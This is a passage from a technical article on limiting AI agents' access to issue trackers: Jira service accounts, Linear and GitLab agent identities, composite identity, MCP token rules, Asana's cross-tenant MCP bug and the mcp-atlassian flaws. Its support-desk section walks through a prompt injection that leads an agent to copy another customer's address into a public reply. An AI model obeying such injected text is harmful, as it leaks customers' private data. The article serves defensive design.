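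Each call also needs its own check, because an agent may still be able to call a tool that is no longer on the list. When Atlassian replaced some tools for Loom, its video product, in October 2026, it removed one of them from the list but deliberately let existing sessions keep calling it by name so that running agents would not fail (Atlassian, 2026). Atlassian does check scopes when a tool is called, since it documents errors for calls whose token lacks a required scope.

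Administrators can also use a permissions page to allow or block reading, writing and searching for each app, and a change takes effect immediately for the whole organisation. According to Atlassian, allowing one of these kinds of access also allows any new permissions of that kind added later, unless the administrator changes that setting. Airut's list of GitHub operations is safer because it does not allow new operations by default.

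The other control, a data security policy, comes closest to limiting access by project. In September Atlassian (2026) announced that administrators could govern MCP access with exceptions for individual apps, classification levels and "spaces", as its newer pages call Jira projects. If a policy blocks a project, an agent that requests one of its tickets receives a reply that the ticket does not exist or that the user lacks permission, even if the user can open it in Jira.

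However, the policy applies to an organisation's agents in general and cannot be narrowed to a single task. Suppose an administrator blocks every project except PAY, then makes an exception for the payroll project so that the payroll team can use its agent there. A developer with access to both projects now has an agent that can read both, whichever ticket it is working on. The announcement mentions reading and writing, but Atlassian's help page describes only reading, so an administrator should test whether agents can still comment in a blocked project.

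The policy applies only to Atlassian's own MCP server. It does not cover API tokens or alternative servers such as the community-built mcp-atlassian, which has security flaws of its own. A service account key can confine an agent to one project in another way, but it bypasses this policy.

### One service account for one project

A service account is a non-human account that an administrator creates, similar to the agent accounts in Linear and GitLab. Because the MCP server applies the account's permissions to every request, those permissions can limit an agent to particular projects, which the scopes cannot do. Glean, which connects agents to workplace software, says its Atlassian integration can reach the projects and spaces that the service account can access.

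For the PAY grant, an administrator would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Create a service account and give it access to PAY alone. Some Jira projects are open to every logged-in user, so the administrator has to look for those and close them to the account.
2. Within PAY, let the account view issues, add comments and change statuses, but not create, edit or delete issues. The write scope then allows more than the account can do, and Jira refuses the difference.
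3. Add a rule to PAY's workflow so that the account can move issues only to "In review".
4. Create a key with the read and write scopes for Jira and nothing for other apps.
5. Use the key to request a ticket in another project, and check that the request fails.

The key should also stay out of the agent's files. Glean adds it to outgoing requests, so the agent never handles it.

The account's permissions cover the project and actions in the PAY grant, but not its 30-minute expiry or its limit of twenty writes. They also outlast each task. If five agents share the account, removing its access to PAY stops all five. Another team needs a second account, because adding its project to the first would let every agent using that account work in both projects.

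As with GitHub's installation tokens, the software that starts the agent has to check the rights of the person who asked for the work. It also has to record who that person is, because Jira's history will show only the service account.

For much of 2026, it has been unclear whether an administrator can give a service account the right scopes. In March an Atlassian employee told a user that the service account form had no preset for the MCP server and that the user would have to select the scopes by hand. Atlassian's feature request *Add Rovo MCP scopes for service account API keys* describes a missing scope for Rovo's search. Jones (2026) found the same scope missing in July, in *API Scopes dont exist*. Atlassian's *Bitbucket scopes are missing under API token for service accounts* reports a similar gap for the company's code-hosting service.

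An agent that works on tickets in one Jira project needs neither of these. Rovo's search spans several apps, while ordinary Jira search has its own scope. Newer documentation is also more encouraging. Under Atlassian's September instructions, administrators create a service account key with "the appropriate scopes", and its November tool list marks all five groups of Jira tools as available with an API token. Some scopes still can't be selected, according to the September page, but its examples are code search and tools for Atlassian's Teams feature.

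A service account can therefore probably hold the Jira scopes that the PAY grant needs. Neither page lists what the form for service accounts offers, so the administrator has to open it to check. Keys for version 1 of the server are worth testing again next year, because Atlassian will switch existing connections to version 2's tools on 1 March 2027.

The workaround in the feature request is a personal token, but a token from a developer with access to forty projects would give the agent access to all of them. Giving the agent its own ordinary user account, with access only to PAY, would keep it to that project, though the company may have to pay for another Jira licence.

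### When the outsider can read the reply

The main objection to scoped tokens is that limiting a token to one project does not prevent leaks within that project. Suppose the fictional company runs a support project with the key HELP. Customers file requests there and can see the public replies to their own requests. Staff can see every request and add internal notes that customers cannot read. An agent has a service account that can read and comment only in HELP.

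One customer's request contains a prompt injection. The agent follows it, opens another customer's request and copies that customer's address into a public reply to the first customer. The agent stays within the HELP project and does nothing its grant forbids. Cato's demonstration may have been such a case, since the data came from Jira Service Management, but Waizel and colleagues do not specify the project.

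The objection is correct about HELP. A project limit is still worth having because it keeps payroll records out of the reply, but it doesn't keep out other customers' details, which a support desk must protect. The company needs finer limits on what the agent can read and where it can write.

| The agent's rights | What an injected request could expose to its author |
|---|---|
| Read all that a support engineer can open, reply publicly | Anything in those projects |
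| Read HELP, reply publicly | Other customers' requests and all internal notes in HELP |
| Read one request without its internal notes, reply publicly | Nothing from Jira that its author could not already see |
| Read HELP, write internal notes only | Nothing directly, though staff may copy from a misleading note |
| Read HELP, draft public replies for a person to approve | Whatever the reviewer fails to notice |

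Limiting the agent to reading one request at a time is the safest arrangement that still lets it answer customers by itself. However, the agent then can't look up how staff solved similar problems before. The company can partly make up for this by giving it published help articles, which contain nothing confidential.

If the agent needs the whole project, the company should separate the right to read from the right to reply publicly. Atlassian's scopes don't do this, since the tool that adds and edits comments requires the same write scope as creating an issue. Account permissions may help, because Jira Service Management normally lets only licensed support staff reply to customers, while other Jira users can add internal notes. A service account without that licence might be unable to reply publicly, but the company would have to test whether the MCP server's comment tool applies this restriction.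 If it doesn't, a gateway has to check whether each comment is public before passing it on.

The gateway has to cover more than comments, because customers may also see a request's title, status and attachments. Atlassian lists a separate tool for status changes that appear in the customer portal. A status reveals very little, but an attachment can hold an entire internal document. Internal notes also carry some risk, because a colleague may trust a false one or follow a link in it, as in the attack that Cato's researchers imagined. The agent should therefore write notes only on the request it is handling.

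Human approval works best if it covers public replies and little else. Zenity Labs observes that approving every tool call is exhausting, which is why many developers let Cursor run without asking for approval. If an agent reads thirty tickets and writes one reply, a reviewer who approves only replies makes one decision instead of thirty-one and has time to read the text.

The approval has to happen on the server, because a user can turn off a prompt in the agent's own software, and a thief with the key never sees it. The gateway should hold the draft, show it to the reviewer with the receiving customer's name, and publish exactly the text the reviewer approved. A list of the tickets the agent read would also help, because a reply about a late delivery should rarely require six other customers' requests. Even a careful reviewer may miss another customer's order number, so the agent's read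 access still needs to be limited.

A comment that the agent posts in the PAY project can leak to a customer if someone has connected the project to Zendesk with two-way synchronisation, as in Zenity's example, even though only employees read PAY's tickets in Jira. Whoever sets the agent's rights needs to find out where each project's comments go, because Jira's list of who can open the project may not include everyone who receives them.

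## Linear and GitLab: giving the agent its own identity

A Jira administrator who wants to limit an agent to one project has to create a suitable account manually. Linear, an issue tracker for software teams, and GitLab, which combines an issue tracker with code hosting, can create one when someone sets up the agent. This agent identity is an account or app user separate from the person the agent works for, and its permissions may be narrower or broader than that person's. Linear and GitLab differ most in what happens when the agent's permissions are broader.

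### Installing an agent in Linear

By default, a program that connects to Linear acts as the person who authorised it. Linear's *OAuth actor authorization* describes an alternative in which an organisation installs the program as an app, and every issue, comment or status change comes from the app itself. According to Linear's *Getting Started* and Linear's *Agent platform*, the installation works as follows:

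1. The agent's developer registers an OAuth application with Linear. Its name and icon will identify the agent to users.
2. The developer adds the parameter `actor=app` to the web address that starts the authorisation. Without it, the token would act as the user.
3. The same address lists the scopes that the agent requests. `app:mentionable` lets people call on the agent by name in issues and documents, and `app:assignable` lets them assign issues to it. Both are optional. An app that installs this way cannot request the `admin` scope.
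4. An administrator of the workspace, which is one organisation's area in Linear, approves the installation and chooses which teams the agent can access.
5. Linear creates an app user with an ID unique to that workspace and issues the token.

The app user cannot sign in to Linear, so it has no browser session that someone could steal. It also cannot manage other users, and Linear doesn't charge for it as a seat.

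When a developer assigns an issue to the agent, Linear records the agent as the issue's delegate, and a human remains the assignee. This keeps a person responsible for the result, but it doesn't narrow the token's scope. An agent with one delegated issue can still read the other issues in its teams.

Linear still labels its interface for agents a Developer Preview, but companies can already use it for coding agents. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026), installing Copilot requires both an owner of the GitHub organisation and an administrator of the Linear workspace. Each approves access to one system, so restricting the agent to certain teams in Linear does not limit its access to repositories.

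Linear's *OAuth 2.0 authentication* lists the scopes for ordinary work. Every token can read, and `comments:create` allows commenting, which together cover two of the three actions in the PAY grant. The third, moving a ticket to "In review", probably requires `issues:create`, which covers updating issues as well as creating them. The agent could then also create issues and edit them. A cautious team could leave out that scope and have the developer change the status.

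The token lasts 24 hours, but the app can renew it with a refresh token, and each renewal provides a new refresh token valid for 30 days. An agent that keeps renewing has access until someone revokes it. For servers that run without a user, Linear offers a different token that lasts 30 days and initially gives access to every public team in the workspace. An administrator can restrict this access and should do so before the agent reads its first ticket.

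### One team, several projects

Administrators can change or revoke an agent's team access at any time. If the agent's developer has subscribed to permission changes, Linear sends the agent's server a webhook, an automatic message about an event. According to Linear's *Developing agents*, the message includes the IDs of the teams the agent has gained or lost and whether it can access all public teams. Linear sends a separate webhook when someone revokes the whole app. These messages let the agent stop work cleanly and delete copies of tickets it should no longer have, but Linear's server has to enforce the change whether or not the agent receives them.

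After a leak, the developer might replace the app's client secret, the password it uses to identify itself to Linear. Replacing the secret immediately invalidates the 30-day tokens for servers but leaves existing installations working, so the developer has to revoke those installations' tokens separately.

An app can have access to all of a workspace's public teams or only to selected teams. Linear documents no way to limit it to one project within a team, and the webhook has no field for projects. Suppose the fictional company's payments team runs PAY, a refunds project and a fraud investigation as three projects in one Linear team. An agent that needs only PAY could also read the fraud tickets and comment on them. The `app:assignable` scope lets people make the agent a member of a project, but Linear describes membership as a way to take part and doesn't say that it restricts access to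 other projects.

The company could move the fraud investigation to a separate team and not add the agent to that team. This is reasonable for a few sensitive projects, but doing it for every project would mean organising staff around the agents' permissions. Otherwise, the company needs a gateway that looks up each issue's project before passing a request on. Linear also lets administrators write guidance for agents, but mentioning PAY there would not restrict the token.

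Linear says that any user with access to the selected teams can interact with the agent, but it does not describe a check that compares the agent's permissions with the user's. If an agent covers both payments and payroll, a developer who belongs only to the payments team may be able to learn about payroll by asking it. Linear's built-in assistant avoids this problem because it can read or change only what its user can already access. For other agents, a company can register a separate app for each team.

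### A key for Claude's own seat

A personal API key takes less work to set up. According to Linear's *API and Webhooks*, the key's creator can give it full access or choose among permissions such as reading and creating comments, and can limit it to specific teams. Like an app installation, the key can't be restricted more narrowly than by team, but the two have different consequences for identity and control.

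| | App installation | Personal API key |
|---|---|---|
| Account that acts | The app user | The account that created the key |
| Who sets it up | A workspace administrator | An administrator, or a member if administrators allow it |
| Finest limit on access | Selected teams | Selected teams |
| Administrative permission | Unavailable | Available as an option |
| Name in the history | The agent | The key's owner |

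Administrators can view and revoke the workspace's keys. However, if a developer creates the agent's key from their own account, the history shows the agent's comments as the developer's.

Anthropic's instructions for Claude Tag, which brings Claude into a company's Slack channels, avoid this by using a separate account. *Connect Linear* tells administrators to create a dedicated Linear seat for Claude, create a personal key from that seat and limit the key to specific teams. Linear's audit log then shows Claude's activity under its own seat. Anthropic notes that only Linear can limit which projects Claude can write to, which administrators do in practice by choosing teams.

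The key stays outside the sandbox where Claude runs code. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that each request leaving the sandbox goes through a program called Agent Proxy. If the destination matches a connection that an administrator has set up, the proxy takes the key from a separate store and adds it to the request. Claude never sees the key, so it cannot write it into a settings file like those that leaked from Claude Code.

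The proxy selects a credential based on a request's destination, but Linear, like GitHub, receives all its GraphQL requests at one address, so only the limits on the key can separate a request about payments from one about payroll.

The administrator also has to choose the Slack channels carefully. In its newer instructions, Anthropic warns that the first credential an organisation adds for a service becomes active in every workspace and channel as soon as someone saves it, unless the administrator restricts it first. A key meant for the payments team would then also be available to someone asking Claude a question in the sales channel. Claude Tag is still in public beta, so this default may change.

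### GitLab's tokens for one project

GitLab can set the narrower boundary that Linear lacks. A project access token works in only one project and cannot create further tokens, according to GitLab's *Project access tokens*. Someone with the Maintainer or Owner role creates the token and chooses its role, scopes and expiry date. GitLab then creates a bot user, adds it to the project and attributes the token's actions to it. Nobody can add the bot to another project, and it doesn't use up a paid licence. On GitLab.com, project access tokens require a Premium or Ultimate subscription, but companies that run GitLab themselves can use them with any licence.

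GitLab warns that, despite the project limit, a token created by an internal user can access every project whose visibility is set to Internal, a level meant for sharing projects widely within an organisation. An agent with a token limited to PAY could therefore access a payroll project with that setting. An administrator should check for such projects, much as a GitHub team has to consider public repositories outside its token's list.

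GitLab's scopes are also coarser than the actions in the PAY grant. The `read_api` scope covers reading, but no scope covers only commenting on issues. The agent would need `api`, which gives complete read and write access to the project's API, including its package registry. The agent's role has to block most of that access, so the administrator should choose the lowest role that lets the agent comment and change a ticket's status.

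The token expires at midnight UTC on its expiry date, which is 365 days after creation by default, so the form cannot set a 30-minute limit. The software that starts the agent can approximate one by revoking the token when the task ends, which invalidates it immediately. That software needs a Maintainer's or Owner's authority to create tokens, and the agent must never have access to the credential that grants this authority.

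Using a new token for each task also makes it harder to trace past work to a particular agent. By default, GitLab deletes a revoked token and its bot user after 30 days and moves the bot's contributions to a shared account called Ghost User. By May, a comment from March may no longer show which agent wrote it. A company that needs this information for longer has to keep its own log or, on a self-managed server, extend the retention period.

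GitLab users can now limit a personal access token to chosen projects and to creating, reading, updating or deleting particular kinds of data (*Fine-grained personal access tokens*). These tokens became generally available in version 19.2, according to GitLab's *Limit credential exposure with fine-grained personal access tokens*, and the owner of a top-level group can set a date after which older personal tokens no longer work there. A fine-grained token can specify what an agent may do more precisely than the `api` scope, but when a developer creates the token for an agent, the agent acts as the developer.

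### Checking the person as well as the agent

With a project access token, anyone who can direct the agent can use the bot's permissions. GitLab's composite identity also checks the person directing the agent. GitLab (2025) introduced composite identity in version 17.8 for an integration with Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, and now includes it automatically in GitLab Duo Agent Platform, its own system for running agents.

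GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity* describes an OAuth token that belongs to a service account but also includes in its scopes the ID of the human who made the request, such as `user:123`. GitLab allows each request only if both the service account and the human may access the resource.

The agent also gets the stricter of two roles, the service account's or the user's. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, the service account has the Developer role, so an agent working for a Maintainer can do only what a Developer can. An agent working for someone with a role below Developer gets that lower role.

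GitLab attributes the agent's work to both the human and the service account. The human is the author of a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) even though the service account opens it. This prevents developers from approving changes they asked for, which is also the purpose of GitHub's rule for Copilot. For a commit that the agent pushes, Git records the service account as author and the human as committer. Since version 19.3, the audit log has also recorded the service account as acting "on behalf of" the human.

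Those records are less complete than the double attribution suggests. The audit events for an agent's API requests cover GitLab's REST interface but omit GraphQL requests and repository clones, so an agent may have read a project even if no such event appears for it. GitLab is also changing agents' comments to show the human who started the session as the author.

Composite identity applies when agents run on GitLab's runners, the machines that carry out automated jobs. It does not cover Agentic Chat in the browser or in a code editor. Scheduled automations don't use it either, because no human starts them. The only limit on what the agent can do in those automations is the role of a dedicated service account.

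### The three rules as sets

Suppose a developer can reach the projects in *H* = {A, B, C}, and an agent's account can reach those in *G* = {B, D}. The developer asks the agent to fix a ticket in B.

| Rule | Projects the agent can reach | What goes beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| User token | *H* = {A, B, C} | A and C |
| Agent account | *G* = {B, D} | D, which the developer cannot open |
| Composite identity | *H* ∩ *G* = {B} | Nothing |

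With the user token, injected text in the ticket could lead the agent to read A or C. With the agent account, it could lead the agent to read D. The developer could also ask the agent about D, making it a confused deputy without any injection. Composite identity prevents all of these reads because the agent account has no access to A or C, and the developer has no access to D.

The result depends on *G* being small, but GitLab's setup tends to enlarge it. GitLab adds a flow's service account to every project where someone enables the flow, whether the flow is custom or built-in. If administrators enable the agent in A and C as well, *G* becomes {A, B, C, D}, and *H* ∩ *G* is {A, B, C}. The agent can then reach the same projects as it could with the user token, though with at most a Developer's role. GitLab confirms that a flow can access other projects open to both the user and the service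 account, even if the user has never run it there.

Composite identity therefore prevents the agent from exceeding the person's access, but it doesn't limit the agent to the task. That requires a third set, *T*, containing the projects named in the grant. For the ticket in B, *T* = {B}, so *H* ∩ *G* ∩ *T* remains {B} however many projects the administrators enable.

Even the enlarged composite rule would let the agent copy something from A into a comment in B, where a colleague with access only to B could later read it. GitLab checks the permissions of the developer who asked, who may see both A and B, but it doesn't check whether the colleague may see A. Limiting the agent to *T* prevents this leak too, because the agent never reads A.

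### Whose permissions should count

A separate identity lets an administrator revoke the agent's access without disrupting the developer's work, and it distinguishes the agent's mistakes from the developer's in the history. Neither advantage requires checking the developer's permissions on every request.

Anthropic goes further and argues that a person's permissions can be the wrong basis for a team's agent. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives the example of three engineers and a product manager working on a bug with Claude in one channel, where no single person's access would always be the right choice. Agents also act on schedules and respond to events after the person who asked has logged off. Anthropic therefore gives Claude the same access for everyone in a channel and describes this as predictable: "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked."

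This also means the agent can have more access than the person using it. Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member who cannot open a repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow it. Tenable, a security company, highlights Anthropic's warning that anyone who joins a public channel gets the agent's access. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so the tracker's access list no longer limits who can read the tickets available to the agent there.

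Anthropic suggests setting a channel's access by its least-privileged member. If one member can reach projects A, B and C, another B and C, and a third B and D, the channel should reach only B, the one project all three share. This applies composite identity to a group, except that an administrator works out the access once and has to revise it when someone joins. The suggestion conflicts with Anthropic's advice in the same article to grant Claude generous access from the start, and Anthropic benefits when customers use Claude more. Anthropic also plans an optional check that requires both the channel's settings and the requesting user's permissions to allow an action, which is close to GitLab's rule.

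Composite identity suits a coding agent better, because one developer usually asks for the fix and takes responsibility for it. It is harder to apply when several people direct the same session. In Linear, for example, a user can redirect Copilot by mentioning it in a comment, so the person who started the session may not have written the latest instruction. To apply composite identity there, a tracker would have to check the author of each new instruction, or limit the agent to actions that everyone directing the session is allowed to take. Scheduled work that runs without a human requester needs an agent account with especially narrow permissions.

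Separate accounts take work to maintain. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* lists drawbacks of service accounts that customers set up themselves, including that they must be created manually, require a maintainer's rights and scale poorly. GitLab's ordinary forms also lack settings that composite identity requires, so a company that wants to use it for an agent outside GitLab's platform has to configure it through code.

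Automating the accounts can cause other failures. Some groups block new members from being added to their projects, and that setting also keeps out the agent's service account. According to GitLab's *Composite identity should work on projects where project members cannot be added*, an agent's session in such a project opened, did nothing and failed without an explanation. The proposed fix, letting these service accounts ignore the setting, would make the agent work but would also let *G* grow in projects whose owners had closed membership.

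## Asana and mcp-atlassian: when the gateway itself fails

An agent usually reaches a tracker through an intermediate program such as an MCP server. A fault in that program can expose data even when every user's credential is valid and narrowly scoped. In June 2025, Asana, a project-management service with more than 130,000 paying customers, discovered such a fault in its own MCP server.

### Up to five weeks of exposure at Asana

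Asana stores the data of many customer organisations, or tenants, on one shared service, and its software has to keep each tenant's data separate. On 1 May 2025 it released an opt-in MCP server that let people search and manage their Asana work through assistants such as ChatGPT. On 4 June it found a bug that could show one tenant's data to MCP users in another.

In a notice to customers quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana said the bug could have exposed "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects" within the MCP user's permissions. According to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your*, that could include discussions and uploaded files. It isn't obvious whether the "MCP user" is the person whose data leaked or the person who received it. The first seems more likely, because Asana offered each customer a list of that customer's users whose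 data others might have read. If so, a company whose only MCP user could open two projects had much less data at risk than one whose chief executive had connected an assistant.

The bug was probably present for 34 full days, from 1 May to 3 June. Asana gave the date it found the bug, and UpGuard inferred that the bug had probably been there since the release. According to TechRadar, Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, which is under 1% of those who pay. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, so the figure probably counts organisations whose data could have leaked, not confirmed leaks.

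Asana said the fault did not result from a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited it or viewed another tenant's data. Still, Asana asked customers to review what they had retrieved through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Even without an attack, an ordinary question to an assistant might have returned another company's task, and the assistant might have included it in a summary without the user noticing.

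### Twelve days offline

Asana took the server down on the day it found the bug. On its public status page, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the interruption as "maintenance" from 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the day it wrote to affected customers. The server returned on 17 June.

Asana also reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). Asana said this let customers choose when to return. It provided logs on request and promised to make a post-mortem available the same way.

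Ngoroth, a developer apparently writing during this outage, reported in *API Access Revoked* that the MCP tools had stopped working, with an error message that gave "unusual activity" as the reason, while a personal access token still worked on Asana's ordinary API. An Asana employee replied that the company was investigating a technical issue with the MCP server. A separate gateway therefore lets Asana cut off agents' access through MCP without shutting down the tracker. However, a developer could respond by giving the agent the personal token, which bypasses any checks the gateway makes.

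### What is known about the cause

Asana attributed the exposure to a bug in its code, which it said it had fixed. The more specific public explanations come from outsiders. In SANS NewsBites, the security specialist Ed Skoudis calls it a logic flaw, and his colleague Lee Neely blames incomplete enforcement of access control. Adversa AI, a security vendor, claims that cached results crossed between tenants.

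These explanations are compatible, but they call for different repairs. If the server fetched a task without comparing its tenant with the caller's, it needed an object-level check before returning the task. If it stored one tenant's answer and reused it for another, a check at the first fetch would not have helped, because the first caller was allowed to see the answer. The server needed to store each answer by tenant and user, or check permissions again before reusing it.

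None of the explanations involves a stolen or forged token. Under each, the server could have identified the caller correctly and still returned another company's data.

### Missing checks in mcp-atlassian

The open-source server mcp-atlassian connects agents to Jira and Confluence. Volunteers build it, and it is separate from Atlassian's own hosted server. Each company runs its own copy, so the server can't leak data to another tenant the way Asana's could, but the company has to secure and update it.

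In early 2026 the project fixed two serious flaws that together involved three missing checks. The severity scores use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Identifier | Severity | What the server failed to check | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27826 | 8.2 (high) | Who was calling, and whether the address the caller supplied was a permitted Atlassian site | 0.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-27825 | 9.1 (critical) | Whether a downloaded attachment would stay inside a permitted folder | 0.17.0 |

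The first flaw affected installations that accepted requests over a network. Anyone who could reach the server could, without a credential, make it send requests to an address of their choice. Their authority came from the server's position inside the company's network, where it may reach systems that outsiders cannot. The danger is greater in any gateway that adds its own credential before it checks the destination, because whoever runs that address then receives the credential.

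The second flaw let a caller choose where the server saved a Confluence attachment. The server wrote the file there with its own permissions on the machine, much like the compiler that overwrote the billing file in Hardy's story. Because an attacker could also supply the attachment's contents, the flaw could lead to control of the server and of any credentials it could read.

Authenticating callers would stop outsiders from exploiting either flaw, but it would not make the file path safe. An authenticated agent may have read injected text that can influence the path it gives to the download tool, so the server has to confine the path for every caller.

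Teams that run mcp-atlassian need at least version 0.17.0 to fix these two flaws. They should also check the project's later advisories, since a gateway needs updates as regularly as any other server that holds credentials.

### The MCP rules for tokens

Anthropic released MCP in late 2024 without built-in access controls, as TechTarget's *Secure MCP servers to safeguard AI and corporate data* notes. The specification now includes optional authorisation, based on OAuth, for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the developer's own computer normally takes its credentials from its environment instead.

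For a gateway in front of a tracker, the specification and its accompanying security guidance contain four important rules:

- Validate the audience. The server must accept only tokens issued for it.
- Do not pass the client's token on. The server must not forward a token it received from an agent to another service.
- Use separate upstream credentials. If the server calls Jira, it needs a token or key that Jira accepts for that purpose.
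- Ask for the smallest scopes. A client should begin with what the task needs and request more only when an action requires it.

The audience check prevents a service from using a token it receives to access another service. Suppose a developer connects an agent to a calendar service, and the same company login system issues tokens for the calendar and for the tracker's gateway. If the gateway checks only that the login system signed the token, a dishonest calendar operator can use the developer's calendar token to access the tickets. To prevent this, the client names the intended server in the `resource` field of its token request. The login system records that server as the token's audience, and the gateway rejects any token issued for a different audience.

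The names have to match exactly. When Asana launched version 2 of its MCP server in February 2026, a developer reported under Asana's *[New] V2 MCP server now generally available!* that VS Code refused to connect because the address in Asana's published metadata lacked the last part of the server's actual address. Asana suggested using the old version until it had resolved the problem. Such failures tempt developers to loosen the comparison, which would weaken the protection.

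Passing a token on creates a different problem: if the agent's token also works at Jira, the agent can bypass the gateway and call Jira directly. The PAY grant's limit of twenty writes would then apply only to calls sent through the gateway, and a thief with the token would have no reason to send them that way. It would also be hard to tell from Jira's logs which calls had come through the gateway.

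Asana follows this part of the guidance. A token for its version 2 MCP server does not work on the ordinary Asana API, so someone who steals one can use it only through that server's tools. The token expires after an hour, but the client can renew it.

Asana's server follows little of the advice on scopes. Its MCP tokens have no separate scopes, and each gives access to every tool, including tools that Asana adds later. Version 2 initially had no tool for commenting on tasks, but Asana said it planned to add one. An agent authorised before that addition would be able to comment without new approval from the user. The agent's actions also appear under the user's name.

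The main new limit is that an agent can access only the workspace the user selects during authorisation, though within it the agent can reach every project the user can. Asana explains the change mostly as a way to save the model from looking up the workspace repeatedly, and an employee added that the company also wanted a security boundary. One user at a software house complained that the limit made the server impractical because his projects are spread over dozens of workspaces. His complaint is reasonable, but the limit protects his clients from one another, much as Invariant's rule of one repository per session would.

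The guidance also covers a confused deputy problem during consent. A gateway may use one registered identity at the tracker for all the agents that connect to it. Once a developer has approved that identity, the tracker may skip its consent screen for later requests. A malicious client could then obtain access through the gateway without the developer's approval. The gateway therefore has to ask the developer to approve each client before it sends the developer to the tracker.

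That problem is easier to exploit when clients can register themselves automatically. Asana dropped automatic registration in version 2 and now requires developers to register each client in advance. Users can see which client is requesting access, and administrators can block it.

### One comment on its way to Jira

Suppose the fictional company puts a gateway in front of Jira, and an agent needs to comment on a ticket in the PAY project. The company has created a service account that can access only that project. The request uses two credentials, here called token A and key B.

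| Hop | Credential | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's client to the company's authorisation server | The developer's login and approval | The server issues token A for the gateway, with permission to read and comment in PAY for 30 minutes |
| Agent to gateway | Token A | The gateway checks the token's issuer, expiry, audience and scopes, then checks the request against the grant |
| Gateway to Jira | Key B, for the PAY service account | Jira checks that the account may comment on this ticket |
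| Jira to gateway, then to agent | None | The gateway returns the result and keeps key B out of it |

The gateway sends key B only to the company's own Jira site, whose address comes from the gateway's configuration. The agent can specify a ticket and the text of a comment, but it has no field for the site. This prevents the kind of attack that the first mcp-atlassian flaw allowed.

Each credential works only at the service it was made for. Jira rejects token A because the authorisation server issued it for the gateway. The gateway rejects key B because it accepts only tokens from the company's authorisation server. However, someone who steals key B can still use it at Jira. The audience rule doesn't prevent this because the key was made for Jira, so the agent must never receive key B.

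The gateway could instead use a token that the developer approved for Jira, but if that token covered other projects, only the gateway would restrict the agent to PAY. The service account is safer if the gateway has a bug, provided the gateway first checks that the developer is allowed to use that account.

### Which failures the rules address

Applied to the failures at Asana and in mcp-atlassian, the token rules help with only some of them.

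| Failure | Would a token rule have addressed it? | Check that was still needed |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-atlassian accepted callers without credentials | Yes, by requiring a valid token for the server on every request | None for strangers, though a valid agent can still misbehave |
| The caller could choose where mcp-atlassian sent requests | Only by excluding strangers | A fixed list of upstream addresses |
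| The caller could choose where mcp-atlassian wrote a file | Only by excluding strangers | A confined folder and few permissions on the machine |
| Asana could return another tenant's data | No | A tenant and permission check on every object, including cached results |

A server can have the first problem and still comply with MCP, because the authorisation section is optional. An administrator therefore can't tell from the phrase "supports MCP" whether a server authenticates callers. TechTarget mentions an analysis that found nearly 2,000 MCP servers without security controls on the open internet.

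Even a perfect token would not have prevented Asana's leak. Suppose a token covered one project in one workspace and expired after five minutes. If the server returned a cached task from another company, the token's limits would not have stopped it. They might have reduced what the token's owner exposed to others, since a narrower session retrieves and caches less. But to prevent the leak, the server had to check each result against the caller's rights just before returning it.

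A team can test for this with two tenants of its own. A test with a single account would not have caught the fault in Asana's server. The team creates a recognisable task in each tenant, requests both tasks from the correct accounts, and then requests each from the other account. It then repeats the requests in a different order, because a cache may leak only after someone else has filled it. Skoudis recommends that penetration testers add MCP to their routine and pay particular attention to authorisation.

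### The gateway as a target

A gateway keeps credentials away from agents by collecting them in one place. Critics can fairly object that this turns many small risks into one large one. If forty teams each keep their Jira key on their own machine, a thief who breaks into one machine gets one key. But if a gateway holds all forty keys, a single flaw such as the file-writing bug in mcp-atlassian may expose them all. TechTarget says MCP servers attract attackers because they have access to sensitive data and can perform privileged actions.

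Part of the reply is that scattered credentials are less safe than the comparison suggests, as the leaks from Claude Code's settings files showed. A central store leaves fewer copies of each credential and makes revocation much quicker, because an administrator doesn't have to track down every configuration file first. Slack, whose assistant Slackbot connects to outside MCP servers, keeps a separate token for each user in its own credential system and lets administrators revoke the tokens centrally.

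Quick revocation helps only after someone notices the breach, so the company also has to limit what the gateway holds. A single administrator key for all of Jira would fully justify the objection. Forty service accounts with access to one project each are better, particularly if the keys sit in separate processes so that a breach of one does not expose the rest. TechTarget recommends granting permissions only when someone needs them and running servers in containers to limit the damage if one is compromised. These measures cost more to run, and forty copies of the same software still share the same bugs. But an attacker would have to break into each copy, which gives the company more chances to notice.

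Short-lived credentials help less than they seem to while an attacker controls the gateway. If the gateway can request a new credential every ten minutes, the attacker can too. The separate system that issues the credentials therefore has to enforce its own limits, such as refusing a payroll credential when no payroll task is running.

Some gateways can avoid storing upstream tokens. For internal services, Slack can send a signed request that identifies the user, and the receiving server verifies the signature and applies its own permissions. An attacker then has no stored user tokens to steal, but anyone who obtains the signing key may be able to impersonate any user.

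Asana had an established service with accounts and permissions, but a new route to the same data still failed to keep customers apart. That is a good reason to evaluate the trust model of Slack's MCP connections, even though Slack tells customers that the connections use its existing security infrastructure and that "there is no new trust model to evaluate".

For most companies with several teams of agents, a gateway is probably worth the concentration of risk if its upstream keys are narrow. A single developer with one project may be better off without one. If the developer's key can access only that project and is stored outside the agent's sandbox, a gateway adds little protection and is another server to maintain. A company that needs a gateway also has to decide whether to host it. Using a vendor's server avoids updates like those mcp-atlassian required, but the server is shared with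 other customers, so a fault like Asana's can expose data outside the company. Running a private copy removes that risk, but the company then has to install security fixes before someone exploits the flaws.

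## GitHub Agentic Workflows: an agent without write credentials

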